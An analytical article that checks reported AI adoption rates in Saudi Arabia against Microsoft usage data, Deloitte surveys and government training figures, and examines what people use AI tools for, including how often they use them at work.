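Unlike percentages, odds have no upper limit, and they change by the same factor, up or down, whether one counts users or non-users. In percentage terms, the share of users rose by 110%, while the share of non-users fell by only 30%. New technologies also tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On the simplest such curve, the logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year, even though growth in the percentage speeds up and then slows down.

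The choice of measure changes which groups seem to have grown fastest. The table uses the rates by sex and age given earlier.

| Group | Growth in the share of users | Growth in the odds of use |
|---|---|---|
| Women | × 1.9 | × 2.9 |
| Men | × 2.3 | × 3.2 |
| Ages 10–19 | × 2.0 | × 3.2 |
| Ages 20–29 | × 2.0 | × 3.3 |
| Ages 30–39 | × 2.2 | × 3.3 |
| Ages 40–49 | × 2.2 | × 2.9 |
| Ages 50–59 | × 2.0 | × 2.4 |
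| Ages 60–74 | × 2.4 | × 2.6 |
| All internet users | × 2.1 | × 3.0 |

The share using AI tools grew fastest among people aged 60 to 74, mostly because it started at 6.2%. Only about 9% of the non-users in that group became users, net of anyone who stopped, compared with 39% of non-users in their twenties. The odds of using AI reflect this difference better, as they grew clearly more among people under 40 than among those over 50. Still, the share grew by a factor of 2.0 to 2.4 in every age group, a narrow range given how much AI use differs between them.

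The doubling may also have taken more or less than a year. Arab News wrote that adoption more than doubled "in 2025", but CST hasn't said in which months it surveyed people. If the two rounds were in January 2024 and December 2025, they were 23 months apart, and the share of users grew by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. If they were just a few months apart, growth was faster than the headlines implied. Since the report is yearly, the best guess is a gap of about twelve months.

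### Three explanations for the jump

The simplest explanation is that more people began using AI tools. If so, other measures of AI use in Saudi Arabia, including those not based on surveys, should have risen by a similar amount over the same period. CST's rate should also keep rising in later years without sudden jumps.

Another possibility is that CST changed the survey. It might have dropped a time limit from the question, or added examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which would remind people of tools they had used. Either change would raise the AI rate without affecting the other results. If CST had instead switched to a sampling method that reaches keener technology users, we would expect the figures for online shopping, tablets and many other things to jump along with AI.

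Some respondents may also have started to recognise tools they already used as AI. Someone who read AI-written summaries in a search engine in 2024 might have answered no, then heard about AI throughout 2025 and answered yes without changing their habits. Deloitte's *Digital Consumer Trends 2025* (2025), a consumer survey in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), found that 20% of respondents had still not heard of generative AI, so some people may have been using it without knowing. If recognition explains the rise, the share of respondents who reported using AI should have risen much faster than recorded use of AI products.

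The similar growth across age groups doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all of them can produce it. If nobody's behaviour changed and a broader question picked up 2.1 times as many people in every group, the rate would have reached 13.0% among the oldest group and 57.4% among people in their twenties. If use really did spread and the odds of use tripled in every group, the rates would have reached 16.6% and 53.1%. The published figures, 14.8% and 55.7%, are each about halfway between the two predictions. Recognition could produce almost any pattern, depending on who noticed the AI in their phones and when.

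Use rose steeply within each sex and each age group, so a sample with more women or more young people can't alone explain the increase. Women's implied weight in the results rose from 42% to 43%, which adds about 0.2 points to the overall rate. CST could still have surveyed better-educated people or fewer foreign workers within each group, which the published results wouldn't show.

CST could easily test this directly by publishing the 2024 and 2025 questions side by side or, if they differ, by giving half of its next sample the old wording and the other half the new wording. Until then, the best available check is whether other answers in the same survey also changed unusually.

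### A warning from hours spent online

One of them did. In 2023, 52.3% of internet users spent more than seven hours a day online, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi internet usage hits 99% in 2023* (2024). The share fell to 48.6% in 2024, as Saudi Gazette's *49% of Saudi internet users spend 7 hours a day online* (2025) also reported, then jumped to 61.3% in 2025. Heavy internet use doesn't usually fall one year and jump the next. The 12.7-point rise is also too large to be chance, because the margin of error would be about 7 points with 1,000 respondents in each year and the clustering assumed earlier.

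The table sets this series beside others from the same three editions. The 2025 figures for places and devices come from Okaz.

| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online seven hours or more a day | 52.3% | 48.6% | 61.3% |
| Go online at home | 84.7% | 87.9% | 77.5% |
| Shop online | 63.7% | 74% | 76.9% |
| Use government e-services | 95.5% | 95.6% | 96% |
| Go online with a computer | 55% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
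| Go online with a tablet | 39% | 37.5% | 39.2% |
| Mobile data per person per month | 44 GB | 48 GB | 53 GB |

Mobile data use grew by 9% in 2024 and 10% in 2025, with no sign of the dip or the leap in reported hours. The check is imperfect because an hour of video uses far more data than an hour of messaging, and much home use runs over fixed lines. But if people had cut back in 2024 and then spent much longer online in 2025, the mobile data would probably show some trace of it.

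Even more strangely, the share of people who went online at home fell by more than ten points in the same year that people reported many more hours online. A change in the questionnaire seems a likelier explanation for both of CST's results than a change in Saudi life. The question about hours also looks sensitive to small changes. The answers in CST's 2024 edition were under three hours, three to six, and seven or more, so someone who spent six and a half hours online had to round up or down.

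If CST had begun reaching keener technology users in 2025, we would expect computer use, tablet use and online shopping to jump. Instead, computer use fell by about three points, and the other two rose by only two or three. The weights also seem steady, since the 2023 shopping rates for women (74.6%) and men (55.7%) imply that women made up 42% of that year's results, about the same as in the next two editions. If something changed between 2024 and 2025, it was more likely the wording of particular questions than the kind of people who answered.

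The changes in hours and home use suggest how much a changed AI question could have affected the results, though they don't show that CST changed it. If the whole jump in hours came from a changed survey, that change raised the odds of being a heavy user by a factor of 1.7. Applying the same factor to AI would lift the 2024 rate from 21.5% to about 31.5%. The drop in home use was larger, a factor of 2.1 in the odds, and a distortion of that size would lift the 2024 rate to about 36.6%. AI use would then have grown by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 rather than doubled. These estimates are pessimistic because part of both changes may have been real, but they still leave a rise of nine to fourteen points.

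### Microsoft's usage data

A measure that doesn't rely on survey answers would help, because it wouldn't depend on how respondents understand "AI tool". Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) provides one, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the period. The estimate starts from anonymised records of activity on Microsoft's own platforms and is then adjusted for differences in operating systems, devices, internet access and population.

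The Saudi estimates are much lower than CST's rate and rise much more slowly:

- first half of 2025: 23.7%, 33rd among the economies listed
- second half of 2025: 26.2%, 32nd
- first quarter of 2026: 29.4%, 30th

The 2.5-point gain within 2025 was among the ten largest in the world, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Saudi Arabia climbed from 30th to 25th, more places than any other country, according to Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์'s *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) put the United States 21st at 33.0%, so the Saudi rate can't have been higher than that. It was probably at least 30.2%, the rate of the 25th-place country a quarter earlier, since use rose in almost every economy.

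By Microsoft's measure, the Saudi share grew by a factor of 1.24 from the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are about ten and a half months apart, so the annual growth factor is roughly 1.28. That is fast by international standards but far short of doubling.

The comparison is imperfect because CST's doubling began from 2024, and neither of Microsoft's reports gives a Saudi rate for that year. We can make a rough guess at one. Microsoft estimated that AI use grew by 35% worldwide between October 2024 and the second half of 2025, and by more than 80% in South Korea, which it singled out for its exceptional growth. Working back from 26.2%, the Saudi rate in October 2024 would have been:

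- at the global pace, 26.2 / 1.35 ≈ 19%
- at South Korea's pace, 26.2 / 1.81 ≈ 14%

The two Saudi estimates for 2025 average about 25%, so use would have grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 from that starting point. Use could have doubled only if it grew faster in Saudi Arabia than even in South Korea, or if there was considerable growth earlier in 2024.

If Saudi use grew at the global pace, Microsoft's rate for late 2024 would have been close to CST's 21.5%. A year later the two measures were about 20 points apart. Either CST began counting people it had missed before, or Microsoft missed many of the people who started using AI in 2025.

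Microsoft could well have missed them. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes Microsoft's estimates, describes them as activity on Microsoft platforms scaled up to represent the whole working-age population. Scaling up requires an assumption about people Microsoft can't observe directly, and Saudi Arabia has many of them. Nearly every internet user in CST's survey had a phone, but fewer than half used a computer in 2025. If people who rely on their phones took up ChatGPT faster than Microsoft's method assumes, its Saudi estimates are too low and understate the growth in use.

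There are still some reasons to take the estimates seriously. Our World in Data names Russia, Iran and parts of China as places where coverage is especially limited, but not Saudi Arabia. Microsoft's table gives identical rates to many neighbouring countries in Africa, which suggests that Microsoft filled gaps with a regional value. The Saudi rates match no other country's, so they are probably based on Saudi data.

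### Deloitte's consumer surveys

Deloitte's surveys, however, suggest more use than CST found. The 2025 edition, whose results were announced on 1 September 2025, covered 2,000 people aged 18 to 50 in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and about 58% of them had used generative AI tools (Deloitte, 2025).

The 58% isn't a Saudi figure, and it probably overstates Saudi use. Deloitte (2026) later gave 49% as the previous year's rate for Saudi Arabia alone. If that came from the same survey and question, and each country supplied half of the sample, the UAE's rate would have been 67%:

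(49 + 67) / 2 = 58

That is close to Microsoft's estimates for the UAE in 2025, 59.4% and 64.0%. For Saudi Arabia, the two companies' estimates differed by about 25 points.

Deloitte's *Digital Consumer Trends 2026 KSA Edition*, published on 21 May 2026, reports a Saudi rate of 66%. It describes these people as "currently using" generative AI, whereas the 2025 edition referred to people who "have used" it. The newer wording is narrower because it excludes someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. If Deloitte's question changed along with its description, the rise from 49% to 66% understates the real one. But Deloitte may have asked the same question both times and summarised it loosely.

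Deloitte's 17-point rise is smaller than CST's 23.7, but it started from a much higher rate, so odds are useful for comparing the two. Deloitte's odds of use doubled, from 0.96 to 1.94. With 1,000 Saudi respondents in each round, the margin of error on the change is about 4 points, or somewhat more after weighting, so chance can't explain the rise. The reports came out less than nine months apart. If the interviews were equally close together, the odds grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, not far below CST's 3.0, but the factor falls to 2.0 if they were a full year apart.

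### Why the levels differ so much

The measures disagree about the level of use even when they refer to roughly the same period.

| Measure | Who | How | Latest share | Share before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST | Internet users aged 10–74 | Probably a survey | 45.2% (2025) | 21.5% (2024) |
| Deloitte | Consumers aged 18–50 | Survey of 1,000 | 66% (2026 edition) | 49% (a year earlier) |
| Microsoft | Residents aged 15–64 | Usage data | 29.4% (first quarter of 2026) | 26.2% (second half of 2025) |

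Age explains very little of the differences. CST's 2025 rates average about 45% for ages 15 to 64, assuming older and younger teenagers use AI equally. The average is only about two points higher for ages 20 to 49, which is close to Deloitte's age range. Internet access doesn't explain the differences either.

Timing may explain part of the gap between CST and Deloitte. CST's rate for those ages averages only 22% in 2024, but its 2025 rate is close to Deloitte's earlier rate. If Deloitte's earlier interviews took place in 2025, the two surveys' rates were close that year, and the 66% is a later reading. Deloitte's rise would then mostly cover the period after CST's doubling, so it couldn't directly confirm the doubling.

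A difference in timing can't explain the gap between Deloitte's and Microsoft's figures. People aged 20 to 49 make up more than three-quarters of Saudi residents aged 15 to 64. If 66% of them used AI in early 2026, they alone would make up at least half of the working-age population, even if nobody younger or older did. Microsoft's estimate for the first quarter was 29.4%. At least one of the two figures must be far from correct, or the companies count different things as use.

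Both are probably true. Deloitte surveys "consumers" and weights its sample by working status and other factors, but its summary doesn't mention nationality. If it reached few migrant labourers, its rate describes a better-connected part of the population. Survey respondents can also count a single try or an AI feature inside another app, whereas Microsoft counts products it can detect. CST's rate falls between the two, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show that it is correct, because both of the other measures are flawed.

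### Do the trends support a doubling?

Everyone who measured AI use in Saudi Arabia more than once found that it rose, but they disagree about how fast.

| Measure | Period | Change (points) | Growth in share | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 2024 to 2025 | +23.7 | × 2.10 | × 3.0 |
| Deloitte | 2025 edition to 2026 edition | +17 | × 1.35 | × 2.0 |
| Microsoft | First half of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | +5.7 | × 1.24 | × 1.3 |

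The two surveys agree better with each other than with Microsoft's usage data. We would expect this if recognition explains part of the rise, because growing familiarity with AI affects survey answers but not usage records. We would also expect it if Microsoft missed growth on phones, so we can't tell from this pattern whether recognition played a part.

The doubling in CST's figures is possible, but it is at the high end of the evidence. The swings in hours online and home use show that CST's survey results can change by more than ten points for reasons that may have little to do with behaviour, and Microsoft's data make a full doubling look unlikely. Deloitte's surveys, however, suggest that much of the rise was real. Use probably grew by at least a third, and the true factor may have been nearer 1.5 than 2.1.

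CST's next edition should give a better idea of how much of the 2025 jump was real, if the survey stays the same. From 45.2%, the 2026 rate would rise to about 54% at Microsoft's pace of growth, about 62% if the odds doubled, as in Deloitte's surveys, and about 71% if the odds tripled again. A rate in the low fifties would suggest that much of the 2025 jump was a one-off caused by the survey, although growth might also have slowed for other reasons.

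## Which tools do people use, and what could explain the rise?

ChatGPT and Gemini were the two most-downloaded AI apps in Saudi Arabia in both 2024 and 2025, but the rankings below them changed considerably. The table combines the top ten from CST's 2024 edition with the six rankings that Middle East AI News reported from the 2025 edition.

| Rank | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
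| 2 | Google Gemini | Google Gemini |
| 3 | ChatOn | DeepSeek |
| 4 | Microsoft Copilot | Grok |
| 5 | Poe | Microsoft Copilot |
| 6–9 | Chatbot AI, Nova, Smith 4, Character AI | Not reported |
| 10 | Chat & Ask AI | HUMAIN |

Most apps on the 2024 list were small chatbot apps, which usually have no AI model of their own and pass the user's questions to a model from a larger company such as OpenAI. By 2025, DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had replaced ChatOn and Poe in the top five. The only Saudi app among the six was from HUMAIN, a state-backed AI company, and ranked tenth.

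### What a download rank measures

CST probably took these rankings from Sensor Tower's download data, and downloads can be a poor guide to use. In 2024, 79.9% of internet users used YouTube, but it was missing from CST's list of the ten most-downloaded apps of any kind, probably because most Android phones come with it already installed. Telegram and Facebook were both on the list, though only 30% and 24.2% of internet users used them.

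Some AI tools also come preinstalled. Many Android phones include Gemini, and Copilot is part of Windows, which ran on 91.1% of computers in CST's 2024 figures. Both may have more users than their ranks suggest. The rankings also don't count people who open ChatGPT in a browser, read AI summaries in a search engine or use an assistant inside a messaging app.

The 2025 download ranking doesn't measure how much people use each app. It includes someone who tried Grok once and deleted it, but not someone who installed ChatGPT in 2023 and uses it every day. Worldwide, people spent 48 billion hours in generative AI apps in 2025, about 3.6 times as many as in 2024, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. The number of sessions grew faster than downloads, so existing users were opening the apps more often.

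The rankings therefore can't show which tools brought in the new users. They also don't show how far ahead ChatGPT was, because CST's 2024 list ranks the apps without giving download numbers.

### Internet access and speed

SPA's August story included an official explanation for the rise. Alriyadh Daily's version, *AI Tool Adoption in Saudi Arabia Surges to 45.2%*, links the growth to the country's digital environment and to "government and regulatory efforts to adopt best practices". Okaz attributed much the same explanation to CST's report itself. CST's July release included no explanation.

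This explanation is too vague to test as a whole, but its parts are easier to check. Wider internet access can explain almost none of the rise, because nearly everyone was already online in 2024. Even if everyone who came online in 2025 had started using AI tools, the adoption rate would have risen only from 21.5% to 22.0%.

Access grew most among people aged 60 to 74. Multiplying their internet penetration by their adoption rate gives the share of everyone in that age group who used AI tools:

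- in 2024, 88.9% × 6.2% ≈ 5.5%
- in 2025, 92.8% × 14.8% ≈ 13.7%
- in 2025 if access had stayed at its 2024 level, 88.9% × 14.8% ≈ 13.2%

If people new to the internet used AI as much as other internet users their age, wider access accounted for just over half a point of the rise of about eight points, and nearly all of the increase came from older people who were already online.

Faster connections are not a much better explanation. The median mobile download speed rose by two-thirds, but a long chatbot answer is a few kilobytes of text. The median connection in 2024 could already download that in under a millisecond, far less time than the chatbot takes to generate it. Speed matters more for making images and video, which a minority of users do.

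The government has also invested heavily in data centres, whose capacity reached 440 megawatts by the end of 2025, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Annual Report*. Local data centres may matter to companies that want to keep their data in the country, but ordinary users don't need them, because a chatbot can answer from a server abroad.

### New chatbots and better Arabic

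AI tools changed more than the network did. DeepSeek and Grok became widely available as free apps in early 2025, which fits the timing of the rise. But ChatGPT and Gemini already had free versions in 2024, so price alone can't explain why so many people started in 2025. Companies also added AI to products that people already had.

Improvements in chatbots' Arabic could also have contributed to the rise. Two of the ten most-searched terms in CST's 2024 edition were the Arabic words for "translator" and "translation", so many people in Saudi Arabia evidently encounter text in a language they can't read comfortably. A chatbot that understands and writes Arabic well is more useful to them than one that works well only in English. If these improvements mattered much, AI use should have grown faster among native Arabic speakers than among, for example, workers from South Asia. Without a breakdown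 by language or nationality, this explanation remains a guess.

The state had been developing its own Arabic model, ALLaM. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* lists one version as appearing on Microsoft's Azure cloud service in September 2024 and another on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in early 2025. These versions were mainly of interest to developers, and most people would never have come across them.

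There may have been no special trigger in 2025. The odds of using AI tools tripled between 2024 and 2025. If they had also tripled in each of the two previous years, the adoption rate would have been about 3% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about 8% in 2023. Those rates are believable, and growth of this kind needs only tools that work and people who show them to each other.

### HUMAIN's Arabic chatbot

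The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025. The company builds data centres and AI models, and its products include laptops and a chatbot (Arab News, *From launch to IPO*, 2026).

The chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, came out on 25 August 2025 on the web, iPhones and Android phones. According to HUMAIN (2025), it accepts spoken Arabic in several dialects and lets users switch between Arabic and English within a conversation. It ran on ALLAM 34B, a larger successor to the ALLaM models. HUMAIN called this "the world's most advanced Arabic-first AI model" in its headline, but the independent check it cited, by the Canadian AI company Cohere, confirmed only that it was the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world. That comparison leaves out ChatGPT and Gemini.

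HUMAIN Chat was available only from late August 2025, so it could not have affected the 45.2% figure if CST finished its interviews before then.

HUMAIN gave no user numbers at the launch. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, gave none a month later in EnterpriseAM's interview *Humain CEO Tareq Amin on Saudi's AI transformation*, where he urged everyone to download the app. By June 2026, HUMAIN's App Store page had 162 ratings, with an average of 4.6 out of 5. Apple shows ratings separately for each country, so these few ratings may not be the Saudi ones.

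CST's rates imply about seven million more AI users in 2025 than in 2024. To account for a tenth of them, HUMAIN Chat would have had to bring in about 700,000 people who used no other AI tool. Tenth place is respectable for an app that was unavailable for most of the year, but no published evidence suggests that it brought in that many.

### AI lessons in schools

Saudi Arabia announced on 10 July 2025 that it would teach AI throughout its public schools (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia to introduce AI education at all grade levels*, 2025). Lessons began in late August, at the start of the 2025–26 school year, for more than six million pupils (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia launches AI curriculum for six million school students this year*, 2025). The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology confirms in its annual report that AI is a mandatory subject at every level of general education.

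The curriculum therefore had at most about four months to affect the 2025 figure, and possibly none, depending on when CST interviewed people. Lessons about AI also may not involve using a chatbot, especially for younger children.

CST's age groups allow a rough test of whether school lessons were a major cause of the rise. If they were, teenagers' use should have risen more than adults' use. Teenagers' rate did rise steeply, but the rate for people in their twenties rose by slightly more, and the rate for people in their thirties by almost as much. If teenagers' odds of using AI had grown by the same factor as those of people in their twenties, their rate would have reached 54.6%, slightly higher than the 53.4% that CST found, so there is no visible extra rise among teenagers for school lessons to explain.

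Even if schools caused the entire increase among teenagers, that would explain only a small part of the national rise. Teenagers make up about 17% of the population in CST's age range, so their 27.0-point increase added 4.5 points to the national rate, and adults added the other 19.

Pupils may have introduced their parents to AI tools, and the Ministry of Education issued a guide to using generative AI in schools. These effects would take time to build up, so they could matter more for the 2026 figure.

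### A million people in training

The government's largest training scheme is SAMAI, also known as "One Million Saudis in AI". The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government's AI agency, runs it with two ministries. SAMAI started in September 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *SDAIA's SAMAI initiative trains 330,000 Saudis in AI*, so it fits the timing of the rise much better than the school curriculum does. Its numbers grew quickly:

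- by mid-2025, 334,000 people trained
- by 25 July 2025, more than 424,000 enrolled, according to Saudi Gazette's *Over 424,000 Saudis enroll in AI training as SDAIA scales national transformation* (2025)
- by 24 August 2025, more than half a million registered
- by 9 November 2025, more than a million

It isn't clear how many of the million finished a course. *A National Celebration*, the Ministry of Education's November announcement, gives "over one million" as both the number of citizens who registered and the number who completed training and received certificates. Almost every free course loses some students, so one of these numbers is probably imprecise. The size of the jump also calls for some caution, because registrations roughly doubled in the eleven weeks after the school year began. The ministry had encouraged pupils and university students to take part, and many people may have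 registered because their school or employer asked them to.

But suppose that all million completed the training, that none of them had used AI tools before, and that all of them did afterwards. Dividing by the 29.7 million residents aged 10 to 74 gives:

1 million / 29.7 million ≈ 3.4 percentage points

That is about a seventh of the rise. The true effect must be smaller, because people who sign up for an AI course are more likely than most to be using AI already or to start soon anyway. If 45.2% of the trainees would have been using AI by the end of 2025 without the course, the course could have added at most 1.8 points.

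SAMAI doesn't help to explain women's lead either. Women were 52% of the participants, only slightly more than their share of Saudi citizens.

The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology runs broader courses in digital skills, some of them on AI. According to its annual report, more than 400,000 people took part in one such programme in 2025, bringing its total over the years to 2.4 million. The report elsewhere gives a figure of 1.06 million participants in digital awareness initiatives. Even those 1.06 million people would add at most 3.6 points, on the same very generous assumptions.

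### The Year of AI and a first place from the ITU

Saudi Arabia designated 2026 its "Year of Artificial Intelligence" to coordinate efforts to spread the technology, according to Arab News. The year began after CST's measurement period ended, so it can't have caused the rise. Only the figure's publication coincided with the launch of the Year of AI, although Alriyadh Daily wrote that the growth itself was "coinciding with" it.

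Two projects announced in September 2026 came too late to affect the 2025 figure, but either might raise the figure for 2026. HUMAIN announced a newer Arabic model, which it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax (TradeArabia, *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax*, 2026). The government and Google announced a scheme to give a million university students access to Gemini (Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, *LEAP 2026 Sees Announcement of Global Initiatives, Academies*, 2026).

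The coverage also repeated that Saudi Arabia ranked first in the world in a "Digital Readiness Framework 2025" from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. This claim is hard to confirm in that form. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology lists two ITU rankings among the main achievements in its annual report for 2025, and neither has this name:

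- first place in the ICT Development Index, a measure of how developed a country's information and communications technology is
- second place in digital regulatory maturity, which concerns a country's laws and regulators

The claim may refer to the first of these, since the ministry uses the phrase "digital readiness" in its description of the index. It could also refer to a separate assessment that is not on the ministry's list, although the ministry would be unlikely to leave out a first-place ranking.

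In either case, the ranking has little to do with AI use. The ministry's description of the index covers infrastructure, broadband and the use of communications services, but doesn't mention AI. A top place for connectivity also doesn't seem to lead to one for AI use, as Microsoft estimates that Saudi Arabia ranked 32nd in the world on that measure in the second half of 2025.

### How far can policy explain the rise?

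One way to be fair to the official account is to give each policy the largest effect it could possibly have had. Suppose that everyone who came online in 2025 took up AI, that schools caused the whole rise among teenagers, and that every person in both training schemes went from non-user to user:

0.5 + 4.5 + 3.4 + 3.6 = 12.0 percentage points

That is about half of the 23.7-point rise, but it rests on unrealistically favourable assumptions, such as counting twice a teenager who took a SAMAI course. The realistic total is likely to be a few points. The sum excludes HUMAIN Chat for lack of user numbers, but the app would have needed millions of users to raise the total substantially.

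A defender of the official account could reply that this sum leaves out most of what policy does. By 2024, almost all internet users already dealt with the government online, so people were used to handling important tasks on their phones. A million trainees may pass the habit of using AI on to their families and colleagues. The state has also spent years presenting AI as good for the country, which may have made people less wary of it. On this view, policy made people readier to use AI, so they took up better chatbots faster than they otherwise would have.

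This is a much better argument, and the large Saudi gain in Microsoft's data for 2025 offers some support for it. But most of these conditions were already in place in 2024, when far fewer people used AI tools. They could help explain why Saudi Arabia responded quickly to something new, though not what it was responding to.

Use also grew in many countries without Saudi Arabia's policies, as Microsoft's estimates for South Korea and the world show. In the neighbouring UAE, ChatGPT replaced the shopping app Temu as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in 2025, and Gemini came sixth, according to *ChatGPT was most downloaded free app in UAE in 2025, Apple says* (Cabral, 2025). The UAE is a weaker comparison than the others because its government promotes AI at least as keenly as Saudi Arabia's does.

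The rise probably happened mainly because chatbots became better, more numerous and more familiar, as they did in most of the world. Government policy and the country's young population may also have contributed, but the published data can't separate their effects. SDAIA could at least isolate the effect of SAMAI training, because it has records of who joined early in 2025 and who joined in November. A survey of both groups' AI use at the end of the summer would have shown whether the training made a difference.

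## What do people use the tools for, and how much of it is work?

Most people who use AI tools in Saudi Arabia use them to look things up. In CST's 2025 results, 80.8% of AI users said they use the tools to find information, twice as many as named any other purpose, and only 17.3% named work tasks. The table multiplies the shares of AI users that Okaz published by the 45.2% adoption rate to get shares of all internet users. The last column multiplies the same published shares by the estimated 13.4 million AI users to get the number of people.

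| Purpose | Share of AI users | Share of internet users | People (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 80.8% | 36.5% | 10.8 |
| Generating ideas | 40.1% | 18.1% | 5.4 |
| Study and education | 37.7% | 17.0% | 5.1 |
| Making images, video or presentations | 25.7% | 11.6% | 3.4 |
| Translation | 25.1% | 11.3% | 3.4 |
| Work tasks | 17.3% | 7.8% | 2.3 |
| Writing | 14.3% | 6.5% | 1.9 |
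| Programming and technical tasks | 13.5% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

The rows overlap because respondents could name several purposes.

Among AI users, 17.3% named work tasks, which is about one in thirteen of all internet users. Middle East AI News called work one of the least common uses "among Saudi internet users", so its 17.3% could be misread as a share of all internet users.

CST's 2024 edition had no list of purposes, so we can't tell which uses grew as the adoption rate rose.

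### Searching, studying and making pictures

Finding information is the broadest purpose on the list and probably the least informative, since it would cover a pupil checking a date, a patient reading about a medicine and a lawyer looking for a regulation. Given that breadth, it's surprising that almost one in five AI users didn't name it.

Adults as well as schoolchildren study with AI. At least 2.4 million or so of the 5.1 million people in that row were 20 or older, since only about 2.7 million AI users were under 20. Many were presumably at university. The Arabic label also covers education in general, so a teacher who prepared a lesson with ChatGPT could have chosen it.

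Okaz gave separate figures for women and men for only two purposes. Besides their lead in studying (42.4% to 32.9%), women were ahead in making images, video or presentations, which 29.7% of female AI users and 21.6% of male AI users named. As shares of all internet users, the figures for making these things are:

- women: 52.8% × 29.7% ≈ 15.7%
- men: 39.4% × 21.6% ≈ 8.5%

Women were therefore almost twice as likely as men to make such things with AI. Part of this gap may reflect the gap in studying, because slides for a class would count under both purposes. Men could well be more likely than women to use AI for work tasks, since far more men have jobs, but neither Okaz nor Middle East AI News reported work use by sex.

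### Why the figure for work is probably too low

CST's respondents included schoolchildren, students, retired people and others without a job, who had little reason to name work as a use. The 17.3% figure therefore understates how common work use is among AI users who have jobs.

The list of purposes also mixes activities (searching, writing, translating and programming) with reasons for doing them (study and work). An accountant who asks ChatGPT about a tax rule and then has it draft an email could choose finding information, writing, work tasks or all three. If many people chose only the activity, the figure for work is too low.

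The published shares give a rough range for how many people use the tools for work. If nobody named more than one of work tasks, writing and programming, the three together would cover 45.1% of AI users, or 20.4% of internet users. If everyone who named writing or programming also named work tasks, the three would cover only 7.8% of internet users. The true share for the three uses combined lies between these figures, but it includes school essays and hobby projects and leaves out people who only searched or translated at work.

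Other surveys suggest that work is a more common use than CST's list implies. Deloitte found that 47% of people who had used generative AI in Saudi Arabia and the UAE had used it for work, though it surveyed only people aged 18 to 50. The share was about 46% in the European Union, where 32.7% of people used generative AI and 15.1% used it for work, according to the Eurostat figures in BCCCI's *32.7% of EU people used generative AI tools in 2025*.

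### A rough rate for people with jobs

Official labour data make it possible to estimate how many workers use AI for work. According to GASTAT's *Labor Market Statistics Q3 2025*, 64.6% of residents aged 15 and over were employed, which includes anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week. Zawya reported from GASTAT's population estimates that children under 15 made up 22.5% of the 35.3 million residents in 2024. That leaves 27.4 million people aged 15 and over:

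27.4 million × 64.6% ≈ 17.7 million employed people

17.7 million / 29.7 million ≈ 60% of residents aged 10 to 74

7.8% / 0.60 ≈ 13%

So about one worker in eight used AI for work tasks in 2025, if everyone who named that purpose had a job. The estimate is the same with the fourth-quarter employment rate of 65% (Saudi Gazette, 2026).

CST's sample has too many women and therefore too few workers, since GASTAT found that 82.0% of men and 31.0% of women were employed. Correcting for this raises the estimated rate among the workers CST reached to about 14%. But if the men missing from the sample are mostly foreign workers who use AI less, the rate for the whole workforce could be below 13%.

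Adding everyone who might have named writing or programming instead would raise the rate to as much as 34%, but only if all of them had jobs and used AI for them, which isn't plausible. The 1.8 million people who named programming and technical tasks equal a tenth of all workers, far more than are likely to write software for a living. Many must be students or people who wanted help with everyday technical problems, such as a broken printer.

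Surveys by consulting firms give much higher rates. PwC's *Middle East workforce embraces AI alongside prioritising job security and skills development* (2025) reports that 75% of 1,286 employees across the region had used AI in their jobs in the previous year. If 75% of all workers in Saudi Arabia had done so, that would be 13.3 million people, about as many as CST's figures imply for AI users of all ages and for all purposes. PwC more likely reached employees in jobs where AI is useful.

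*Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, found that 94% of respondents in Saudi Arabia used AI for work, study or personal purposes. The researchers collected their data between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, around the time CST's rate was 21.5%. They used online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys on the internet, so the 94% is a poor guide to AI use among drivers, cleaners and building workers. They may also have counted more things as AI than CST did.

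### One firm in three

GASTAT measures business use of AI through a yearly survey of workplaces such as shops, factories and offices. In 2025, 33.1% of them used AI, up from the 27.6% that Arab News' *Saudi businesses step up AI use as adoption reaches 27.6%* (2025) reported for 2024.

The press reported this as a rise of 20%. That is correct as a relative increase:

(33.1 − 27.6) / 27.6 = 5.5 / 27.6 ≈ 20%

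A Saudi Gazette article on Zawya said that use had "increased by 20 percent, bringing the overall adoption rate to 33.1 percent". That was a relative increase, and the rate rose by only 5.5 percentage points, from 27.6%. The article didn't give the earlier rate, so a reader could easily conclude that it had been 13.1%. Its growth rates for cloud services are also relative. It reported a 5.4% increase in the share of cloud customers with online office software, which rose from 53.5% to 56.4%.

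Arab News published rates for several sectors in both years:

| Sector | 2024 | 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | 52.8% | 61.1% | +8.3 |
| Finance and insurance | 44.7% | 52.9% | +8.2 |
| Education | 42.1% | 51.0% | +8.9 |
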